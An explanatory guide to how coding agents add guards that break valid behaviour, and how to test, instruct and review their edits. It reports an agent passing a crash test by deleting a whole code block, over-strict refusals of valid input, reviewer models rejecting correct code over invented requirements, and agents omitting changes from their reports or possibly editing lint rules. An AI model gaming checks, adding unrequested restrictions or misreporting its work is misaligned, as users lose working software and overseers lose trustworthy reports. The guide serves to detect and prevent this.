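Agents often write tests for their own edits, and the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the edit and the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with 449 tasks in which models wrote both patches and tests. Among the first patches that passed the models' tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The models then revised their patches against the tests they could see. More patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 22% to 25% for Claude and from 33% to 36% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the experiment shows why tests that guided an edit are poor evidence that it is correct.

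Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. They analysed the Python code without running it, looking first at assertions, the statements that compare a result with what the author expected:

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assertions, such as a check for an exact value | 85.37% | 88.1% |
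| Ambiguous or unclassified assertions | 11.58% | 1.46% |
| Variety of edge cases | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Signs that a test may pass or fail at random | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The agents' tests covered almost twice the variety of edge cases, but the analysis counted only a short list of values written directly in the tests, such as null, zero, −1 and empty text. For `import_order`, tests with such values would mostly confirm that the function rejects bad rows. They wouldn't show that it had started to reject Mr O'Brien's valid row. An ambiguous assertion may also check enough, since the analysis recognised assertions by name and may have failed to classify a good one.

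A useful test must also accept correct code that differs from what the test's author had in mind. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches from coding agents. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up wrote tests that reproduced the original fault in 59.29% of tasks. The tests also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every incorrect one in only 9.21% of tasks. This standard is severe because misjudging a single patch fails the whole task.

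Attempts to strengthen tests can make them too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and in 53 of them the new tests required some detail peculiar to the human fix.

### Running each test with and without the patch

An easy precaution is to run every new test on the old code too. Mohsin and colleagues built this into an agent's search for a fix. The agent wrote a short test to reproduce the reported bug, and the system ran it with and without the patch. If the test failed without the patch and passed with it, the patch had changed the relevant behaviour. If the test passed both times, it had never triggered the bug, so the system gave the patch no credit and moved the search to another part of the code.

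The agent resolved 52.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues with this comparison, and 47.4% when the researchers removed only the run on the reverted code. An issue counted as resolved if the agent's fix passed the benchmark's own tests, so some of these fixes may have undetected differences of the kind that Wang and colleagues found.

A reviewer needs two kinds of test for added guards. The first checks that the function now rejects bad input such as `ana@`, and it should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. The second checks that the function still accepts valid input, such as Mr O'Brien's order, and it should pass on both versions. If an agent discarded every test that passed on both, it would lose the tests that show whether the edit broke something for existing customers.

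Mohsin and colleagues also trained a model to write better tests. Their main method rewarded assertions that caught faulty patches, and the resulting tests accepted correct alternatives 78% of the time. In a separate trial, they also penalised assertions that rejected correct patches, and acceptance rose to 84%. These tests also caught slightly more faulty patches, 88.0% instead of 87.4%. The researchers did not try this version on other benchmarks.

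### Fixes that stop a crash

The gap between a simple test and a full comparison is especially clear in security fixes, because the simple test is easy to pass. The flaws in AutoPatchBench came from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. Meta's basic repair program, using several models, produced a patch that stopped the original crash in about 60% of 113 cases. Only 5% to 11% of the cases still counted as solved after ten more minutes of fuzzing and a comparison of the program's internal values with those of the human fix.

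Security experts then checked 44 patches by one model, Llama 4 Maverick, that had survived the extra fuzzing. The comparison had passed all 5 patches that the experts considered correct, but also 7 that they rejected. It had ruled out the other 32, all of them bad, which saved the experts a good deal of work, but it couldn't replace them.

Newer agents do much better, though the gap remains. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws whose causes were not at the point where the program crashed. On average, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when the researchers also tried related attacks, compared outputs on harmless inputs and ran the projects' tests. For the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. Without the comparison of outputs, the average solve rate would have been 8.1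 percentage points higher.

The most common fault in these patches was too little protection. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed a later check, 41 had added a guard that blocked one route to the flaw and left others open. Guards that refused valid inputs were less common, appearing in 3 of the 18 Codex patches that only the output comparison caught. Another agent, Buttercup, passed the crash test on a network-analysis program by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

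Estimates of how often security patches damage other behaviour vary widely. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 6,080 patches for six recently disclosed flaws. Of these, 26.0% were clean fixes, while 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, in some cases by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Some of the instructions deliberately included false information, which lowered the success rate. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports an average score of 0.832 out of 1 for keeping tested functions working, but only 0.251 for security. Those scores depend on what the tests covered.

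### What a proof can leave out

A machine-checked proof that a program can't crash is much stronger evidence than a crash test, because it covers every possible input. But it establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. Consider this version of `import_order`:

```python
def import_order(row, db, fraud, log):
    raise OrderRefused("order not accepted")
```

If a crash means any exception other than `OrderRefused`, this function never crashes. It also never saves an order at the wrong price or lets a fraudulent order through. A proof checker would rightly accept all three statements, even though the function refuses every order. A patch can likewise meet Shen and colleagues' security condition by rejecting the dangerous input, so they needed a separate comparison of outputs on harmless inputs.

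To exclude the useless version, the proof must also cover the contract's main requirement, which is that if nothing fails, the function saves every valid order that the fraud service clears. An agent that adds a stricter email pattern could still prove that the function never crashes, but not that it saves all of these orders.

Another approach is to prove that the old and new versions behave identically on all valid inputs. No method can settle whether they do for every pair of programs, as Meta points out, but a proof may be feasible for a short function. It would also have to cover the database and the fraud service, or include explicit assumptions about them.

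### Giving the comparison to the agent

An agent can use the results of a comparison to repair its own edit. Curtail, which sells a comparison tool called ReGrade, tested this on 88 models from 24 AI labs. ReGrade records web requests to one version of a program, replays them against another and reports what changed. Curtail's *More bugs fixed* (2026) describes the main test, in which agents tried to repair a Python program with and without ReGrade's report. The program had 18 planted bugs that changed its behaviour without causing obvious failures. All 88 models fixed more bugs with the report, and the typical model fixed 126% more.

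It is unsurprising that the report helped, because the agents without it had no record of how the program used to behave. Curtail did rule out the length of the added text as the explanation. In its *AI-Generated Code Safety and Security*, a study of 17 models that the company paid for and conducted with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, random text as long as the report made little difference on average.

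Curtail's *AI coding hallucinations* (2026) counts unintended changes, which are changes to working code that the agent was not told to touch. The researchers traced each one to its cause by removing one edit at a time and replaying the requests, and a reviewer could do the same by hand. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.27 unintended changes per attempt without the report and none with it. For the typical model, the report cut them by more than 86%.

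In a separate experiment, 191 of 548 AI patches (35%) that passed every functional test changed the program's behaviour. Curtail sells a comparison tool and so has an interest in a high figure, but it has published the main benchmark and its data so that others can repeat the work.

A score of zero, like any clean sample, does not rule out unintended changes. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on at least 30 attempts with the report, so by the formula above, up to 9.5% of attempts could still contain one. Muse Wonder, a Meta model, also scored zero, but its minimum was three attempts, which allows a rate of up to 63%. The count also covers only the replayed requests.

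## Instructing agents and reviewing their changes

Reviewers can find harmful guards by comparing the code before and after an agent's change, but a clear request can prevent many of them. If the request is vague, the agent has to decide which inputs the code should accept and what it should guarantee in return.

### Vague requests

Each of these requests could lead an agent to edit `import_order` in ways the user did not intend:

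| Request | What the agent might do | What the user might have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| "Make this safe" | Refuse every order whose fraud check does not finish | Stop attackers from adding lines to the shop's emails |
| "Make it robust" | Save an order at a price of 0 when the price lookup fails | Never save an order at a wrong price |
| "Make it production-ready" | Add timeouts, retries, stricter checks and masked logs, all with guessed settings | Stop a stuck fraud service from holding up other orders |

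"Robust" could mean that the function always returns an order number, or that it never returns one for a wrong order. If the price lookup fails, the first meaning calls for code that continues and returns an order number anyway, while the second calls for code that stops without returning one.

"Make this safe" becomes a usable instruction once it names the threat, the boundary where the guard belongs, the behaviour to preserve and what the agent should report:

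```text
Threat: an attacker can put a control character, such as a line break,
in a customer's email address and so add lines to the emails we send.
```

Boundary: check the address in import_order, after the existing strip().
Do not add checks anywhere else.

The function must still accept every other address it accepts today, and save it exactly as it does today. The caller discards a row after OrderRefused, so a database or fraud-service failure must still reach the caller as a different exception. The log lines must not change.

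Report: list every input or event that the new version treats
differently, with the old and new results. If you think another guard
is needed, describe it but do not add it.
```

The check has to come after `strip()`, which removes a line break from the end of an address. If the agent put the check first, the function would refuse rows that it now accepts. The instruction also includes the reason `OrderRefused` has serious consequences. Anthropic recommends giving reasons like this because its models can generalise from them.

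A user who doesn't know the threats can first ask the agent to list them without editing anything, then choose which to address.

Naming the threat may not be enough, because the agent can add a check that also rejects valid input. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to store text from users in web headers, the information sent along with a web page. A line break in the text lets an attacker add headers. When Qwen3-Coder-30B received only the task, it left out the check for line breaks in all five attempts. When it also received descriptions of relevant weaknesses, it blocked line breaks, but four of its five attempts accepted only a single language in the language header and so rejected valid lists such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`.

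Al Mamun and Uddin's own system, SecGent, also tells the model to preserve the required behaviour, and tests the code for security and function. Four of its five attempts blocked the attack and still accepted valid text. SecGent differs from the simpler method in several ways, so the example can't show which of them helped.

### The vendors' wording

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish wording that users can copy. Anthropic's is an optional sample prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to build more than the user requested. It includes the line "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." It also includes instructions to trust internal code and validate only at system boundaries.

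OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.3-Codex contains a full prompt for the company's coding agent. The prompt forbids broad exception handlers and "success-shaped fallbacks" (substitutes that make a failure look like a success). Under "Behavior-safe defaults", it instructs the agent to preserve intended behaviour, to "gate or flag intentional changes", and to add tests when behaviour changes.

Suppose the user has also asked for a safer import. A literal reading of the two prompts would treat the agent's earlier edits as follows:

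| Agent's edit | Anthropic's sample prompt | OpenAI's Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter email pattern | Allowed, because the row comes from outside | Forbidden if the agent knows that the old behaviour was intended |
| Price of 0 after a failed lookup | Depends on whether the agent trusts the database as internal | Forbidden |
| Two-second limit on the fraud check | Allowed, because the service is external | Allowed if the agent points out the change |
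| Refusal when the fraud check times out | Allowed, for the same reason | Probably forbidden as a silent default |
| Masked order numbers | Not covered | Forbidden if the agent knows that staff need them |

OpenAI's wording covers more of these edits, but much of it works only if the agent knows what the old behaviour was for.

Anthropic's wording can mislead an agent when an internal guarantee is false. Suppose the shop's code has a comment stating that every product has a price, but staff can now add products without one. For such a product, `price_of` returns `None`. An agent that relies on the comment will leave out a check, and `import_order` may save an order with no price. The Google and Cloudflare outages of 2025 also began with faulty data from inside each company. A better rule would let an agent omit a check only if it can point to the code that enforces the guarantee, such as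 a database setting that forbids empty prices.

OpenAI's prompt can mislead an agent in other ways. An agent that took the ban on broad handlers literally would remove the one in the import loop, and one unexpected error would then stop the import of the whole file. OpenAI also tells the agent to make "reasonable assumptions" and not to end with questions unless it is truly blocked. An agent that needs a time limit for the fraud check would therefore pick one itself, although the limit affects how many orders may have to wait, which the owner should decide. OpenAI accepts that users may want more clarification in practice.

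Both pieces of wording were written for models that have since been replaced, and Anthropic advises testing any technique that names one model before applying it to another. Neither guide gives figures for how its wording affects guards. The best evidence that such limits work is still *ParanoiaEval*, where excess work fell sharply when the user's instruction limited it.

Mohsin and colleagues wrote a "defensive programming" prompt that addresses false rejection. It tells the agent to fix the reported fault, try empty, extreme and malformed inputs, and put guards at the entry point. The agent must then confirm that valid inputs still work, since "a defensive check that rejects a valid case is a new bug". But the prompt also lists clamping as a possible response to unusual input, and clamping cut the restaurant's order from 250 glasses to 100.

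The paper gives no separate score for this prompt. Mohsin and colleagues ran it alongside seven others, and 305 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were solved with at least one of the eight. That total doesn't show how many problems were solved with the defensive prompt, or whether that prompt caused fewer false rejections.

### What security reminders cost

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measured how security reminders in a prompt affect the code that models write. The researchers gave models 392 tasks, each asking for the server side of a small web application. They ran ordinary tests on each program, then attacked it with exploits prepared by security experts. One version of the prompt didn't mention security, another gave a general reminder to follow good practice, and a third gave an "oracle" reminder that named the weaknesses the exploits would target.

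The general reminder considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but made no significant difference to the others. The oracle reminder gave every model its highest share of programs that both worked and were secure, but it generally reduced the number that worked at all. Few users could write such a reminder, because they would have to anticipate every weakness.

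Three studies from October 2026 tested newer models. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They added one sentence, which asked for code that met the functional requirements and was also secure. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, reran BaxBench's 28 scenarios with detailed security requirements selected from Farinha's own manual. Al Mamun and Uddin gave Claude Code a security-focused prompt on 48 tasks. The table shows the results without and with the added instructions:

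| Study | Model | Working programs | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| Farinha | Claude Opus 4.5, single call | 26 → 21 of 28 | 17 → 18 of 28 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7, agent, FastAPI framework | 23 → 18 of 28 | 16 → 15 of 28 |
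| | Claude Opus 4.7, agent, Flask framework | 24 → 19 of 28 | 18 → 16 of 28 |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Claude Sonnet 5.5, agent | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% |

The single sentence greatly improved security for three of the four models, with little loss of working code. It also included a reminder of the functional requirements, which may have limited the loss, but Wu, Ge and colleagues did not test a version without that part. With Farinha's detailed requirements, each run produced five fewer working programs, and the number that were both working and secure hardly changed.

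In the single-call run, six programs failed ordinary tests that they had passed without the requirements. Four of them were too strict:

- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request that contained an unfamiliar field.
- One rejected a request that didn't state the format of its data.
- One refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied.

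The other two had ordinary bugs. Farinha objects that the tasks never stated the values the tests would use, so the stricter programs could be reasonable designs. That objection is fair for a new application without users. In an existing application, the same password rule would lock out customers with short passwords if the program also applied it at sign-in.

Farinha's samples are small, with one attempt per task, and the three studies used different tasks and models, so they don't establish that longer instructions always lead to less working code. However, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had already warned that optimising prompts for security might further reduce how well agents' code works.

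A general reminder also can't supply facts that the agent lacks. Even with the reminder, the models in Wu, Ge and colleagues' study seldom prevented programs from revealing private information or contacting addresses that an attacker chose. The user has to specify which data are private and which addresses are off limits, because the agent needs to know this to write the right guard.

### Reviews that find too much

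A team can ask a second model to review an agent's edit, but the reviewer may object to correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming exercises, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to judge from the code and the written requirement alone, without running any tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, two of the models wrongly rejected correct solutions at these rates:

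| What the reviewer had to provide | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 58.5% | 34.1% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a corrected version | 73.2% | 36.0% |

The longer prompts caught more real faults. GPT-4o accepted four faulty solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, and none when it also had to explain and correct the code. But the number of correct solutions it wrongly rejected rose from 43 to 120. The models are old and the exercises short, so a current model may do better on a real pull request.

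Across all five models, 48.2% of the mistaken rejections were based on a supposed logic error, often without an example input that would expose it. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement the reviewer had invented, and 13.2% on a supposed boundary error, such as using `<` instead of `≤`.

An agent that acts on such objections can add harmful guards to sound code. Suppose the database forbids empty prices, but a reviewer objects that `price_of` might return `None`, so the agent adds a line that replaces `None` with 0. The tests pass and the reviewer withdraws the objection. The new line does nothing until someone changes the database to allow empty prices, and then the shop charges 0 for every product without a price.

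Repeated reviews make a mistaken objection more likely. If a reviewer wrongly rejected correct code 36% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken objection in three reviews would be 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. A single model will probably repeat its verdicts on the same code, so the real figure should be lower.

Jin and Chen suggest that the reviewer should cite the requirement that the code breaks and give an input that shows the failure. They also tested a filter that runs the original code and the reviewer's correction on the same tests:

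- If both pass and give the same results, the filter dismisses the objection.
- If only the original passes, the filter also dismisses it, because the correction has broken something.
- If only the correction passes, the objection stands.
- If both fail, the reviewer looks again.

On HumanEval, the filter cut the average rate of mistaken rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%. GPT-4o's rate of accepting faulty code rose from 0% to 1.8% because a few faulty programs passed the available tests. For edits to existing code, the filter also has the advantage of keeping the original unless a test shows it is wrong.

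### Reviews that find too little

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes the opposite problem. In 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for ten common situations and then reviewed it. They caught the critical production fault 13% of the time when the review request was open-ended, and every time when the researcher asked about the relevant situation.

One task was to write a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The models added a lock, unprompted, to stop two threads from changing the list of jobs at once. But the lock works only within one copy of the program. If a company runs two copies, both will carry out every job, and customers may pay twice. In open review, four of the five models never mentioned this problem, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. All five explained it when asked what would happen with two copies.

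The questions named the circumstances that caused the fault, such as 1,000 clients calling at once or a table with 500 million rows. The 100% result therefore shows that the models could work out the consequences of a situation they were given, but not that they would have thought of the situation themselves. The post also doesn't report whether the same questions produced false alarms about sound code.

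Telling an agent to be more hostile to its own code may not help either. Mohsin and colleagues told an agent to assume that its own fix was wrong and to reject swallowed exceptions and clamped values. Between 78% and 85% of these reviews changed no code. The agent solved 184 of 500 problems with these reviews and 189 in a single attempt without them, and the reviewed run took more than four times as many steps.

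A reviewer will probably do better by asking about how the shop uses the program. For `import_order`, the reviewer could ask what happens to a row if the price lookup fails but saving still works, or what happens if two copies of the import read the same file. The reviewer should confirm each answer by running the code.

### A review checklist

A person or a model can use this list to review an edit:

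1. Compare the edit with the request, and move any guard that the request doesn't cover to a separate pull request.
2. For each new condition, try to write a valid input that it would refuse.
3. For each new handler, name the failures it should catch, and check what the caller does afterwards.
4. For each fallback value, check whether a real result could look the same.
5. For each new refusal or time limit, find out whether the caller discards the work or tries again.
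6. For each value from outside the program, check what happens if it is missing or malformed.
7. Find the people and programs that use any output the edit changes, including log lines.
8. Ask about slow services, simultaneous requests and several copies of the program.
9. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs, and compare the differences with the agent's note.

A model that uses the list should be allowed to report that it found no problem. OpenAI explicitly allows this in its Codex prompt, and also instructs the agent to look for behavioural regressions and missing tests when a user requests a review.

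### Automatic rules for broad handlers

A linter is a program that checks source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Common Python linters, such as Ruff and Pylint, have rules against broad exception handlers. A simple rule of this kind needs only a few lines:

```python
import ast

BROAD = {"Exception", "BaseException"}

def broad_handlers(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
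        if not isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            continue
        caught = ast.walk(node.type) if node.type else ()
        names = {n.id for n in caught if isinstance(n, ast.Name)}
        last = node.body[-1]
        passes_on = isinstance(last, ast.Raise) and last.exc is None
        if (node.type is None or names & BROAD) and not passes_on:
            yield node.lineno
```

The function reports the line number of every handler that catches almost every exception, unless the handler ends by re-raising the same exception. It therefore also reports a handler that turns every failure into `OrderRefused`.

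The rule would catch the handler that set the price to 0. It would also report the correct handler in the import loop, so the team needs a way to allow exceptions, such as a comment that gives the reason. If the team applies the rule only to new or changed handlers, the reviewer won't have to sort through warnings about old code.

The rule misses most of the agent's other harmful edits, including the handler that refused orders after a timeout and the default tax rate of 0. An agent can also satisfy the rule by listing ten specific exceptions and handling them all the same way. The changes therefore still need review when the rule reports no violations. The reviewer should also check that the agent hasn't changed the rule.

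### A note of every behaviour change

The pull request should include a note that lists every change in behaviour, even those that the agent considers improvements. For the repaired `import_order`, the note might look like this:

| Input or event | Before | After | Cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name empty, or no "@" in the address | Refused as "name or email missing" | Refused with the specific reason | 300 |
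| Nothing on one side of the "@" | Order saved | Refused | 2 |
| Control character inside the address | Order saved | Refused | 0 |
| Connection lost during the price lookup | Row kept for a later attempt | Lookup repeated once; row kept if it fails again | 40 |
| Fraud check takes more than 10 seconds | Function waits for the answer | Row kept for a later attempt | 500 |
| Any order that reaches the log | Log shows the address | Log shows a customer tag | About 1,000,000 |

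The change in the first row is easy to overlook because the function still refuses the same orders, but a partner's software might search for the old message. The counts help the owner decide which changes need attention, and they should come from real records, not the agent's estimate.

The agent may leave changes out of its note, so the reviewer should compare the note with the results of the differential test. If the test finds a difference that isn't in the note, the reviewer should send the edit back to the agent. The reviewer should make this comparison even when the agent reports no changes.

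Teams can put the standing request for this note in a repository's instruction file. Codex, for example, automatically adds the contents of files named `AGENTS.md` to its conversations. OpenAI's prompt calls for very concise final messages, so teams should state in the file that the list must be complete. Agents' poor record with logging requests suggests that they don't always follow such files, so an automatic check should also block any pull request without a note.
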